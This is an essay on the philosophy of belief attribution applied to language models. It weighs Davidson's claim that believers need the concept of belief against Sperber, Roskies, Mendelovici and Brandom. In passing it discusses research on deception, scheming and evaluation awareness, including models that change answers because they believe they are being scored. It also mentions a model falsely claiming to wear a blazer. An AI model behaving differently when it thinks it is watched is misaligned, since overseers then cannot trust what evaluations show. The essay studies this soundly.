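# Must a language model represent its own beliefs before we can attribute beliefs to it?

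## What a belief report says about a model

Researchers who evaluate large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write "the model believes that P", where P can be any statement, such as that Paris is in France, that a patient has kidney disease, or that the conversation is a test. A sentence of this form is a belief report. People also make belief reports about each other, small children and dogs, mostly without wondering what the sentence commits them to.

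The commitment matters more with language models. One worry is that when we say a model believes that P, we imply that it grasps its own beliefs, as though it had to contain a thought like "I believe that P" for the report to be true. An evaluator who has only watched a model answer geography questions has no evidence of such a thought.

Evaluators who test a model for deception have to say something about what it believes, because to deceive is to mislead someone knowingly. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, observe that researchers also define sycophancy and scheming in terms of beliefs and intentions, and that MASK, a test of lying, assumes that models have beliefs which testers can elicit and compare with what the models assert. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) traces many of the obstacles in deception detection to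 the fact that whether a misleading answer is strategic or a reflex depends on the beliefs behind it. If every belief report also implied that the model knows its own beliefs, many claims in safety research would go far beyond what the experiments support.

### The parts of a belief report

*Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "Galileo believes that the earth moves". Galileo is the subject, believing is the attitude, and the that-clause gives the content. Someone could hope or fear the same content. The belief is true if the earth moves and false if it does not, but the report is true as long as Galileo has that belief. Likewise, "the model believes that Lyon is the capital of France" may be a true report of a false belief.

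The sentence also has an ascriber, the person who makes the report, who need not use the subject's words. Galileo would have said "La terra si muove", but an English speaker can report the same belief in English. The subject may even have no language. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested treating a report as a relation between the subject and a sentence, and accepted that a mouse "fears true" a certain English sentence about the cat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* fairly objects that nobody has explained what it is to fear true a sentence in a language one does not know. This is a problem for Quine's analysis, but not for the observation that a report can use words the subject doesn't know. An English speaker can correctly say that a Czech who has never heard of English believes that Superman can fly.

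That freedom has a limit. In most sentences, two names for the same thing are interchangeable: if Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, then Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. Inside a that-clause the swap can go wrong. Lois Lane, in the Superman stories, works alongside the reporter Clark Kent and admires the hero Superman, and has no idea that they are one man. Now consider this argument:

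> Superman is Clark Kent.
> Lois believes that Superman can fly.
> So Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly.

Within the story both premises are true, and the conclusion looks false. Lois would certainly reject it, and many philosophers find it hard to say that she believes it without realising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* explains why, using the parallel case of whether Clark is strong. Lois sincerely accepts the sentence "Clark Kent is not strong", so it is natural to infer that she believes what it expresses. If swapping the names were legitimate, she would also believe that Clark Kent is strong, and would be contradicting herself. But she isn't being irrational, because she doesn't know that Clark is Superman. Some philosophers defend the swap and explain the oddness away, so this is strictly an apparent failure.

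The that-clause of a belief report is an indirect context, which means that swapping one name for another name of the same person can make a true report false. This can happen in reports about models too. Suppose the head of a company tests its customer-service assistant by posing as a customer and asking for a refund. "The model believes that the customer wants a refund" may be true, but "The model believes that the head of the company wants a refund" is false on its natural reading. An evaluator who wrote the second report while studying whether assistants favour powerful people would attribute to the model a motive it did not have.

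For all this to happen, Lois must have two ways of thinking about one man and fail to connect them. She does not have to think about those ways of thinking or about her beliefs. Gottlob Frege, who first posed the puzzle, held that words in a that-clause refer to their senses, the ways they present things. This is primarily a claim about the ascriber's sentence, so it does not by itself require Lois to think about her own ways of thinking, though it may seem to.

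### What the ascriber must grasp, and what the subject must grasp

Anyone who says that a model believes that Paris is in France needs the concept of belief, which is the capacity to think of someone or something as taking things to be so, rightly or wrongly. They also need to understand what the model is said to believe. If they mean the report sincerely, they have a second-order belief, which is a belief about a belief.

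A belief report doesn't settle what the model must understand to have the belief. In "The model believes that Paris is in France," the that-clause is about Paris and France. The word "believes" is outside that clause and is part of the speaker's description of the model. Taken at face value, the report attributes to the model a belief about a city.

People understandably confuse these requirements. In "I believe that P", the ascriber and the subject are the same person, so the subject has whatever the ascriber needs. Adults who talk about other adults can also assume that the subject has the concept of belief, so they don't have to ask whether the report requires it. That question becomes unavoidable when the subject is an animal, an infant or a language model.

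Pronouns provide independent evidence that a belief report can include ways of thinking that the subject does not share. Suppose Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics." Smith thinks of himself in the first person when he says "I", but Alice does not think of him that way. If she did, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she would believe that she herself was going to solve the problem, which is not what Smith said. Similarly, a person who points at Clark Kent and says "Lois believes that he is strong" need not suppose that Lois could point at him. These cases concern pronouns and not the concept of belief, so they do not prove that the concept belongs to the ascriber alone, but they do refute the general assumption that the subject must share whatever the ascriber uses.

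Everyday practice partly supports the same conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes for most of a lifetime that a descendant of Hegel was born in Louisville, Kentucky, though the belief hardly ever plays a part in that person's mental life. Other people sometimes recognise what we think better than we do, especially when the truth would embarrass us. So a person can have a belief without representing it at the time, or while sincerely denying it. But the people in these examples have the concept of belief and merely fail to apply it, so the examples are consistent with Donald Davidson's view that no creature can have beliefs without that concept.

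The worry about "the model believes that P" therefore has two versions that need different answers. The first is that the sentence says the model represents its own beliefs. This is mistaken, because the speaker needs the concept of belief to make the report, but the report doesn't attribute that concept to the model. The second is that nothing can have beliefs unless it represents them as beliefs. This is a claim in the philosophy of mind, and it needs an argument that the grammar of belief reports can neither supply nor refute.

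### Four reports

Evaluators make belief reports with very different contents, and the difference matters more than the shared verb suggests.

(1) The model believes that Paris is in France.

(2) The model believes that it is being tested.

(3) The model believes that the user believes that P.

(4) The model believes that it believes that P.

Report (1) attributes a first-order belief, one that is not about anybody's beliefs. Report (2) attributes a first-order belief that is also self-locating, because the model must take the test to be happening to itself, and not just to a system that is in fact itself. Report (3) attributes a belief about a belief, so it is true only if the model can represent someone as believing something. Report (4) attributes a belief about a belief that is also self-locating, because the model must represent the belief it is about as its own.

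The worry amounts to saying that (1) cannot be true unless (4), or something close to it, is true as well.

Reports like (2) are common in work on evaluation awareness, the study of whether models register that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a grading model to read other models' output, with one category reserved for text in which a model explicitly changes its answer "because it believes it is being evaluated, watched, or scored". The grading instructions exclude ordinary careful reasoning unless the text explicitly links it to being evaluated or watched, and the paper presents its rates as lower bounds on how often models put thoughts about evaluation into words. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 7 and counts remarks about being in a simulated environment as awareness. In *A Model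 Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the grading model sees only the reasoning that the tested model writes out, not the question. When a question asks for an assessment of a supplied answer, ordinary remarks about assessing that answer can therefore look like remarks about being assessed. One of the researchers labelled 50 of these reasoning texts by hand and agreed with the grading model on 47. This is good evidence that a person and a grading model read the texts alike, though a text can still leave out what the model has registered.

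All three sets of instructions call for signs that the model believes it is being tested, but none requires it to comment on its own beliefs. A model that writes "this looks like a benchmark question" is commenting on its situation, which is relevant to (2) but doesn't settle (4).

Experimenters can use stories to test for (3). *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tested whether models attribute to a character the belief that fits what the character could see. The stories involve painters and colours, and the character sees only one painter's action. The experimenters varied the order of the actions so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour mentioned. Three models with about 3 billion adjustable parameters failed or answered unreliably. One of them scored 87 per cent overall but did much better in one order than in the other. Three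 models with about 7 billion solved the task in either order. The two groups therefore differ in what they can do with other people's beliefs, but one of the smaller models could still be a good subject for (1).

### What "the model" refers to

So far this report has used "the model" without saying what the term refers to. The answer is not obvious, and a rough account of how developers build these systems shows why. They train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin 2026) describes how directions in the space of activations correspond to features of the text. For example, to continue "Michael Jordan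 plays", the network combines the features for the two names and retrieves the associated feature for basketball.

Developers then train the network further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this second stage as refining one character, "the Assistant", out of the many that the network learned to simulate from human writing. Finally, developers may make the network an agent by adding software that lets it search the web, run programs and receive the results.

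A belief report about "the model" may therefore be about the network, the character or the whole agent. Marks and colleagues regard it as fraught to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the character, as one does with people in a story. They mention a Claude model running a vending-machine business that told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. One might say that the character believed this. They explain the claim only by saying that the network drew on the human characters in its training text, which doesn't require the network to have a belief about clothes. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, notes that self-descriptions of this sort have no connection with anything the system can do, which counts against attributing the belief to the whole agent.

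Shevlin doubts, however, that talk of characters can fully explain an assistant's behavior. When an actor plays an angry man, the actor's real intentions explain the performance. If nothing behind the Assistant character has beliefs, it is hard to explain how an assistant takes in new information and acts on it while keeping a steady purpose.

There are also finer divisions, since one network serves many conversations at once and successive steps of a single conversation may run on servers in different states. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, concludes that our conversational partners are virtual entities tied to particular threads of conversation, and speaks of their "quasi-beliefs". Keeling and Street (2026) describe Jonathan Birch as holding instead that these characters are projections in the user's mind, because the processing behind a single character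 may involve several models. On that view, a belief report about the character is false whether or not the character represents its own beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network carries far more information from one token to the next than the transcript alone, enough to support a lasting subject within a conversation.

An experiment by Smolin and Wilder shows that the choice has practical effects. They had two models reason about uncertain cases, such as whether a certain player in a game of hidden roles was the werewolf. They sampled five separate stretches of reasoning for each case and asked several times for a probability after each one. Differences between the stretches of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers for a given case. So "the model believes that this player is the werewolf" can be true of one run and false of another run of the same network.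 This hardly matters for (1), because training presumably gives every run the same geographical information. But it matters a great deal for (2), because some of the conversations a network is having at any moment may be tests while others are not, so "it" should refer to something that is in only one conversation.

### How apt the word "believes" is

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the best-known advice on this vocabulary. If Alice asks her friend Bob and a simple chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi, she might remark that both of them knew. Shanahan considers the remark harmless shorthand, but it leaves out a difference between Bob and the chatbot. The network on its own predicts which words are likely to come next, and knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. Attributing beliefs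 to the whole chatbot is at least not a category mistake, but Shanahan still declines to do so in the full sense, because a simple chatbot cannot check what it says against the world.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan clarified that his point was about when the word "believes" is appropriate, which is a matter of degree. He rejected some readers' interpretation that such systems are nothing but text predictors and can never have beliefs. On his account, the word applies most naturally when somebody checks whether a pot is full of water and then speaks and acts differently. A bare network is far from that case, and a chatbot is a little closer. The word needs fewer caveats still for systems that take in images, then for those that can fetch web pages or run code, and then for those that control a body. According to the summary on Imperial College London's *Large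 Language Models* page, the limitation is not inherent, and overcoming it would gradually make more literal talk of belief legitimate.

Today's assistants rank fairly high on this scale. Shevlin points out that they search the web, examine images and call other software, so the case against the simple chatbot of 2022 does not apply to them unchanged. He also thinks that whether a system has beliefs never depended much on how it works inside. He calls belief a "shallow" concept, which people apply based on stable patterns of behaviour, whereas pain or nausea may depend on particular bodily mechanisms.

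A system moves up Shanahan's scale through contact with the pot, whether or not it has a view about its own view of the pot. Shanahan does write in the original paper that belief in the fullest sense requires "a capacity to distinguish truth from falsehood", which sounds more demanding. But he explains this capacity chiefly as an ability to update on evidence, and in a footnote he separates the point from Davidson's argument about belief and language. An agent that runs a program, gets an error and corrects its answer seems to have that ability. Davidson would ask whether the agent must also grasp that it had taken something false to be true.

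## Does having beliefs require the concept of belief?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that nothing has beliefs unless it has the concept of belief. On his view, an agent that corrects itself after an error had a belief to correct only if it can understand that it was wrong. He was writing mainly about animals, and wanted to show that creatures without language do not think, but his argument applies to language models too. If it is sound, "The model believes that Paris is in France" is false of any model that doesn't understand what a belief is.

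### Davidson's argument

Davidson spread the argument over both essays. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, puts it together in four lines, which in slightly different words are:

> Anything that has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
> Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
> Anything that has the concept of belief has language.
> So anything that has propositional attitudes has language.

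Propositional attitudes are states such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is so. The opening line is plausible, because nobody can hope that the cat went up the oak without believing a fair amount about cats and trees. The next two lines, the concept premise and the language premise, are controversial. The conclusion follows if both are true, so anyone who thinks that dogs have beliefs has to reject at least one. The concept premise is the important one for language models, because it would make having beliefs depend on understanding what a belief is.

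Davidson also had a shorter argument against animal belief. It starts from an example by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm thought it obviously right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson pointed out that the oak was also the oldest tree in view, and it hardly makes sense to ask whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in view. Which description we use ought to make a difference when we report a belief, so Davidson doubted that we were attributing a belief at all. Roskies replies that this kind of argument is a fallacy, because even if beliefs and sentences both draw such fine distinctions, it doesn't follow that only a creature with sentences can draw them. Davidson himself thought the example showed at most that there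 can't be much thought without language, which is why he needed the longer argument.

Malcolm's compromise was that the dog can believe that the cat went up the oak, but only a creature that is aware of its own awareness can have the *thought* that it did, and that takes language. Davidson rejected this, using an example about a coin to argue that a creature cannot have beliefs unless it can also have thoughts in Malcolm's sense.

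### The coin in the pocket

Someone believes there is a coin in their pocket, then empties the pocket, finds no coin and stops believing there is one. According to Davidson, they are surprised only if they also notice the contrast between what they believed and what they now believe, and realise that their earlier belief was false. That realisation is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief, and a person without that concept might be startled by the empty pocket but not surprised.

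Davidson then claims that nobody can have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind. If so, every believer has the concept of belief. In the words that Roskies quotes, a subject needs "to have a belief about some belief", but Davidson does not claim that a subject needs one about every belief. A person can believe that Paris is in France without thinking about that belief.

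The argument is weak where it requires every believer to be able to judge that an earlier belief was false. A believer plausibly has to be able to change its mind, because a state that no evidence could dislodge would hardly be a belief about what is in a pocket. But changing one's mind only means having a belief and later not having it, and Davidson himself says that this falls short of surprise. The coin example shows that some believers judge their earlier beliefs false, but not that all believers could. In "Rational Animals" Davidson says he wants to claim that they all could, and his support for this comes from his views about error.

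Whether the concept premise is plausible also depends on what it takes to have the concept of belief. Roskies distinguishes three readings. On the most demanding, a subject must understand false beliefs well enough to pass psychologists' standard test. On the intermediate reading, it must be able to attribute mental states to itself or others. On the weakest, it need only appreciate that things may not be as it takes them to be.

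### Children who fail the false-belief test

*Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* describes the standard test. Experimenters tell a child that Sally leaves a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenters then ask where Sally will look for it when she comes back. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief should say the basket. Children of three and younger reliably say the box, where the marble really is. Children typically begin to succeed at about four, according to *Longer looking to agent with false belief*.

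Yet three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". It would be very odd to deny that a child who says this, and then crawls under the bed, believes that the ball is there. Roskies concludes that if having the concept of belief means being able to pass the test, the concept premise is false, because these children would have beliefs without having the concept.

Work with infants complicates this. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect, so experimenters can use looking time to infer what the infants expected. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes the best-known study, by Onishi and Baillargeon, of 15-month-old infants. An actor left a toy in one place, and it moved to another while the actor was away. The infants looked for less time when the actor came back and searched the original place than when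 the actor searched the new one. They seemed to expect the actor to act on a false belief.

Roskies uses this result to put Davidson in a dilemma. If the infants don't understand false belief, then presumably neither do three-year-olds who can already talk, and the concept premise is false. If the infants do understand it, they have the concept of belief before they can really speak, and the language premise is false. The argument about animals fails in both cases, but only the first case helps someone who wants to attribute beliefs to a model without attributing the concept. If 15-month-olds understand false belief, then three-year-olds do too, and probably fail the Sally test because answering strains their language or self-control. In that case, three-year-olds are no longer examples of believers without the concept, and can't be used against the concept premise.

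So it matters what the infants understand, and psychologists disagree. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) ran a similar experiment with 16-month-olds but changed the actor partway through. The infants expected the new actor to act on the first actor's belief, whether it was true or false. By nine months, infants do not assume that one person shares another's goals and preferences. Someone who understood what beliefs are would know that they belong to particular people, so this is good evidence that the infants were doing something simpler than reasoning about beliefs.

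Other results suggest more understanding. In *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019) had one person move a ball from a box to a cup while another was away, then tell her when she returned, "The ball is in the cup!" Infants looked longer if she still reached for the box, apparently because they expected her to learn from what she had heard. The study also shows that infants of this age understand some speech, so they are poor examples of creatures without language. Infants of 7 months are much better examples, and *Longer looking to agent with false belief* reports an effect at that age, though not at 6 months.

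Airenti (2015) argues in *Theory of mind* that infants watching a scene and three-year-olds answering a question face different problems, so success at one need not predict success at the other. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill's account in *Awareness of Belief* (2001) helps explain how this could be so. He separates knowing that people have different beliefs from knowing that beliefs can be false. Imagine someone who can follow a map of Bielefeld to the university but has no idea why following it gets her there. She can tell a good map from a bad one by whether it gets her where she's going, but she doesn't think of it as representing the town. Someone could treat beliefs the same way. She could tell from what Molly has seen that Molly will take an umbrella, without ever thinking of Molly's belief as something that could be true or false. Butterfill calls this mindreading, as opposed to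 interpreting.

If infants are mindreaders in this sense, they lack the concept of belief that Davidson had in mind, and three-year-olds may well lack it too. The evidence leans that way, mostly because of the experiment with the newcomer, but is not conclusive. In a commentary on Roskies, Ulrike Pompe-Alama adds that children may need to attribute attitudes to people before they can form a full notion of false belief. If so, having attitudes cannot require the full notion.

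Roskies admits, however, that nothing in Davidson's texts shows that he had the false-belief test in mind. Davidson's own example, the coin, involves only one person.

### Expecting two toys and seeing one

On the weak reading, a subject has the concept of belief if it understands that things may not be as it takes them to be. This fits the coin example, because being surprised by the contents of one's own pocket doesn't require any opinion about other minds. It also fits Davidson's habit of treating the concepts of belief and objective truth as a pair.

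Roskies argues that infants meet this condition long before they talk, citing a 1992 study by the psychologist Karen Wynn. Wynn put a toy behind a screen while five-month-old infants watched, then added a second toy. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Wynn found the same pattern with other small sums and subtractions, up to three objects. The infants were more than a year away from speaking, and other primates, which never learn to speak, also look longer when something violates their expectations. If longer looking is a sign of surprise, and surprise shows that a subject has the concept of belief, then the concept does not require language.

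Roskies suggests that the child may form an image of two toys, compare it with what is now in view, and give priority to what is in view. As long as the child does this, we might say that it distinguishes belief from reality.

Davidson can reply that the infants were only startled. The looking times show that the infants expected two toys and registered that there were not two, but not that any infant judged its expectation false. A thermostat also compares a setting with a measurement and responds to the difference, and no one thinks it has discovered a mistake. The infant's case is far more complex, but the comparison Roskies describes is of the same general kind.

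The reply weakens Davidson's argument from surprise, though. He brought in surprise because it seemed observable in a creature without assuming that the creature had language. He discussed Donald Weiss's example of Arthur, a superdog from another planet who has no language and has never met another creature. Arthur heats a piece of metal and fails to hammer it into shape. He paces about, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised, then he had thoughts about his own beliefs, but he did not think Weiss was entitled to describe Arthur as surprised. Yet if even Arthur's behavior isn't enough to tell surprise from being startled, it is hard to see what could be, apart from speech. In that case, surprise gives Davidson no independent reason to accept the language premise.

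Suppose instead that what Wynn's infants did is enough for having the concept of belief. Then the concept premise may be true, but it requires very little. Any system that forms expectations, checks them and revises them when they turn out wrong would have the concept. That would include the agent that runs a program, gets an error and corrects its answer.

### Attributing mental states to others

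On the intermediate reading, a subject must be able to attribute mental states but need not pass the Sally test. Some animals can probably attribute simple mental states. Roskies cites an experiment by Hare and colleagues in which low-ranking animals approached food near a dominant male only when he could not see it. (Roskies calls them rhesus monkeys, but according to the paper's title, they were chimpanzees.) So if the premises are about attributing states such as seeing, the language premise looks false.

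Attributing beliefs as such is harder, because the subject would have to think of others as having representations that explain what they do. Roskies finds no compelling evidence that any non-human animal does this, so the language premise may be true on this reading. But the concept premise then needs support, because it isn't clear why a creature would have to attribute beliefs in order to have any.

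One possible answer is that a subject must be able to think of itself as a believer to have beliefs. Roskies objects that the dependence seems to run the other way, because a subject that can believe things about its beliefs must already be able to believe things. This objection is reasonable but not conclusive, because two abilities can arise together, as buying and selling do, and Davidson did say that the propositional attitudes come as a set. But he would still have to show that believing and thinking about belief are related in this way, not just that they might be.

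According to Roskies, Davidson's argument seems convincing because readers change what they mean by "concept of belief" halfway through. If having the concept takes only sensitivity to one's own mistakes, it is plausible that every believer has it. It is plausible that the concept requires language if having it takes a mature understanding of minds, but no single meaning makes both premises plausible. This diagnosis seems right about animals, but it leaves open whether every believer must have the concept in the demanding sense, which Davidson also argued for.

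### Whose mistake is it?

Davidson's best argument concerns what makes something a mistake. Suppose trainers teach an octopus to choose a card with a V on it and avoid one with a W, and one day it chooses the W. The trainers call this an error, but all the octopus's choices, including this one, fit some other rule, such as "choose the V, except in dim light". We then need a reason to say that it broke the trainers' rule instead of following the other one correctly. If the only reason is that the trainers find their rule more natural, the error exists only from their point of view. Davidson concluded that a creature makes mistakes of its own only if it can recognise that it may be wrong. And a creature that cannot be wrong has no beliefs. Butterfill quotes him writing in 1999 that a believer must know "that one may be wrong".

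This argument is much better than the one about the coin, because it explains why changing one's mind isn't enough. The octopus might stop choosing the W after going without its reward, but that wouldn't settle whether it had corrected a mistake or simply acquired a new habit.

Davidson thought that other people supply what the octopus lacks. In his example, two people see a lion, and each hides behind a tree and sees the other hide. After this happens a few times, each comes to connect lions with the other's reaction. One evening, in poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. Because of the connection they have learned, that person's reaction can now fail to match the other's. Davidson compared this with measuring distance. A person fixed to one spot can tell what direction something is in, but needs a second point of view to tell how far away it is. He admitted that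 he did not know how to prove that communication is the only way to acquire the idea of objective truth, though he could not think of another way.

Roskies has two objections to the appeal to other people. First, the lion story doesn't require speech, since the two observers only have to see each other act. Second, to treat another person as a second point of view on the world, I must already take that person to be part of the world, so I can't get the idea of a world from comparing our points of view.

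A further objection concerns the concept premise. Suppose there has to be a fact about whether the octopus was applying the trainers' rule or some other one. Davidson proposes that the octopus must be able to think "I was wrong". But the same question arises about that thought. What makes it about being wrong, rather than about going hungry or dim light? If some further fact about the creature's history or behavior can answer that, then a fact of the same kind could have answered the question about the V and the W, without any thought about error. If nothing can answer it, the second-order belief is as indeterminate as the first-order one. So although Davidson was right that mistakes need a standard, he did not show that the believer must represent it.

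Pompe-Alama similarly holds that one can believe something without classifying one's state as a belief. One needs the concept of belief to recognise that one has a belief, and the concept may be essential for people who have to justify what they do.

### Sperber's regress

The discussion so far has been about whether believers must be *able* to think about beliefs. Some people who worry about belief reports have a stronger idea in mind: that to believe something is to represent oneself as believing it. Sperber (1997) gives a brief, decisive argument against this idea in *Intuitive and reflective beliefs*.

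Write Bel(P) for a representation in Mary's mind that means "I believe that P". Is having that representation enough for Mary to believe P? It isn't, because she could entertain it in other ways. She could imagine believing that the earth is flat, or wish that she believed in an afterlife, or wonder whether she believes that her brother is honest. For Bel(P) to make her a believer in P, she has to take Bel(P) to be true, which means that she has to believe it. If believing always consists in representing oneself as believing, the requirement applies again:

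Suppose a person can believe something only if she believes that she believes it. Then Mary believes P only if she believes that she believes P. This second belief requires a third, that she believes that she believes P, and the third requires a fourth, and so on without end.

This series never ends, and each representation in it counts as a belief only because of the next one, so there is never a belief for the others to depend on. Needing infinitely many beliefs may not be a problem in itself, since people arguably have infinitely many already. Mary believes that there are no kangaroos on Jupiter, though she has never thought about it, because it follows at once from other things she believes. Unlike the representations in the series, though, that belief depends on ones she already holds.

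Sperber stops the regress by describing how a mind uses its representations. Some are in what he calls a data-base, or, in Stephen Schiffer's phrase, a belief box. This means that the mind freely uses them as premises when it draws conclusions and decides what to do, not that they sit in a known place in the brain. A mouse's representation of an approaching cat, for example, sets off its plan to flee. Sperber leaves open whether to call this representation a belief, since the mouse has neither a language nor the concept of belief. But he concludes that Mary must have some beliefs that count as beliefs because of what her mind does with them, not because she has labelled them.

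Davidson required only that a believer have the concept of belief and some beliefs about beliefs. A person with a thousand first-order beliefs and a handful of second-order ones would meet this requirement without starting a regress, so the regress does not refute him. It does rule out the view that a model's belief that Paris is in France would have to *consist in* something like "I believe that Paris is in France".

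Sperber also describes beliefs that do depend on representing representations. Lisa, a young girl, hears her science teacher say that there are millions of suns in the universe. She has only ever used "Sun" as a name for one thing, so she doesn't fully understand the sentence, but she trusts the teacher and will repeat it. We would naturally say that she believes there are millions of suns, but her data-base instead contains the information that the teacher said so and that the teacher is reliable. Sperber calls the resulting belief reflective. Its content is first-order, yet Lisa could not have it without being able to think about what someone said. So a report with a simple that-clause can be true because of a more sophisticated state than its wording suggests.

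### Belief as self-ascription

Mendelovici, in *Propositional Attitudes as Self-Ascriptions*, defends a view that comes close to the one Sperber attacks, but with a way out of the regress. The view is that people have the attitudes of everyday psychology because they ascribe those attitudes to themselves. (David Lewis also described believing as self-ascription, but he meant something else, which does not involve any thought about belief.)

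Mendelovici observes that what goes through our minds often has less content than what we believe. Someone who thinks that George is a bachelor may not have the whole meaning of "bachelor" in mind, but on reflection they would say they mean an unmarried man. Mendelovici holds that being ready to say this is enough to give the passing thought its fuller content, much as a stop sign means *stop* because people accept that it does.

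We have most of our beliefs even while thinking about something else. Mendelovici calls these standing beliefs, and proposes that we have them because we are disposed to accept them as our own. On this account, a driver's recurring impulse to swerve off the road is not a standing desire if the driver does not accept it as something they want. Likewise, a person has a standing belief that George is a bachelor if they are disposed to accept that they believe it.

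This account requires the subject to be ready, for each standing belief, to represent itself as having that belief. To do so, it needs the concept of belief and a way of thinking about itself, which is more than Davidson required. The account avoids Sperber's regress because the ascribing thoughts have what Mendelovici calls immediate contents, which we are aware of by introspection and which don't depend on any further ascription.

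It is less clear that the account avoids Sperber's original complaint. Mendelovici takes a conscious belief that it is raining to be a state with a content such as "it is true that it is raining". But Mary could suppose or imagine that it is true that it is raining without believing it, so adding "it is true that" to what she represents does not make her state a belief. Mendelovici objects to the alternative, on which a state is a belief because of its role in the mind. Sue offers a recruiter a bribe because she wants a job and believes the bribe will get it for her. Her wanting the job explains the bribe. If wanting were only being in a state that leads to such actions, Mendelovici argues, it could not explain why the state leads to them. This is a difficulty for Sperber's data-base. But accepting a slightly circular explanation of the bribe seems easier than giving up the distinction between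 believing and imagining.

The everyday cases from the previous section also count against this view of standing beliefs. People sometimes sincerely deny beliefs that their friends can plainly see they have. Mendelovici might answer that such people would accept the belief if they reflected long enough, but some of them never would.

Mendelovici's account is less of a problem for evaluators than it looks, for two reasons. First, it is explicitly about the attitudes of everyday psychology and sets aside states that the subject cannot access. Second, Mendelovici mentions a simpler way to extend the account to standing beliefs, which is to treat them as dispositions to have the corresponding conscious beliefs. This version wouldn't require the subject to think about its beliefs.

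A language model asked "Do you believe that Paris is in France?" will usually say yes, so it has at least the outward form of the disposition that the account requires. It is less clear whether the model has immediate contents. Mendelovici prefers to explain these through conscious experience, though the account doesn't require this. If the model lacks them, an evaluator can't supply them, because on Mendelovici's view ascribed meaning is always meaning *for* whoever ascribes it. A stop sign, for example, means *stop* for drivers and not for itself. Likewise, if the contents of a model's states came only from the people studying it, they would be contents for those people and not for the model.

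### Belief as commitment

The philosopher Robert Brandom sets a social requirement for having beliefs. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, he equates beliefs with doxastic commitments, or commitments to something's being so. A person who believes that the shop closes at six has, in effect, taken a position that others can hold them to. They must give a reason for it if challenged, and they can use it as a premise in deciding when to leave. Brandom argues that people can give reasons for what they do only within a wider practice of making and defending claims. Even intending to put a ball through a hoop requires knowing what would have to be true for the attempt to succeed.

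In Brandom's wider philosophy, speakers keep track of what each of them has committed to and is entitled to. If I say that the shop closes at six, you may now hold me to the consequence that it will be shut at seven, whether or not I have thought of it. So a believer must be able to make claims, respond to challenges and treat others as bound by their claims, but it doesn't need the word "believes" or any equivalent. Brandom regards such words as a later addition that lets people say openly what they were already doing when they kept track of each other's commitments. His demand is therefore more social than Davidson's, but easier to meet without a theory of belief.

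Brandom's account handles parrots well, since a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" can't tell what else saying so commits it to, but it deals badly with Malcolm's dog, which nobody expects to justify barking up the oak. Anyone sure that the dog has a belief about the cat will conclude that Brandom has described a special kind of belief, the kind one can assert and defend.

Today's assistants can do much of what the scorekeeping practice involves. They draw consequences from what they have said, defend it, and withdraw it when a user finds a contradiction. But holding someone to a claim requires that they stay the same for long enough, and a claim made in one conversation does not normally bind the same network in another. If assistants undertake commitments at all, the thing that undertakes them probably lasts only as long as one conversation. People believe many trivial things that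 they would lose nothing by being wrong about, so having nothing to lose by breaking its word would not show that an assistant lacks beliefs.

### What changes when the subject produces language

Davidson used the premise that the concept of belief requires language to argue that animals have no beliefs. The premise cannot exclude language models in the same way, because they produce fluent language. But their fluency does not show that they have the concept of belief, since language could be necessary for the concept without being sufficient.

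Davidson held something close to this converse. Roskies notes that he thought language both necessary and sufficient for having attitudes, and in "Rational Animals" he says that communicating in language is enough to show a grasp of the contrast between what someone believes and what is true. But by language he meant more than producing well-formed sentences. A speaker must also mean something by its words and understand what others mean and think. He wrote that a machine could not mean *dog* by "dog" unless it had the right kind of history with dogs. He also said that a computer that prints flight times does not know when the flight to London leaves, because it doesn't know what a flight is or where Turin is. Still, he saw no reason in principle why an artifact could not think.

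Today's models have much of the background knowledge that the timetable computer lacked, but their exposure to dogs is mostly through what people have written about them, plus pictures for models that accept images. Someone who follows Davidson will therefore ask whether models really use language. On his view, they have the concept of belief and can have ordinary beliefs if they do, and have neither if they don't. Everyone else can ask whether having beliefs requires the concept of belief at all. If it doesn't, an evaluator does not have to settle whether a model understands belief before reporting that it believes Paris is in France.

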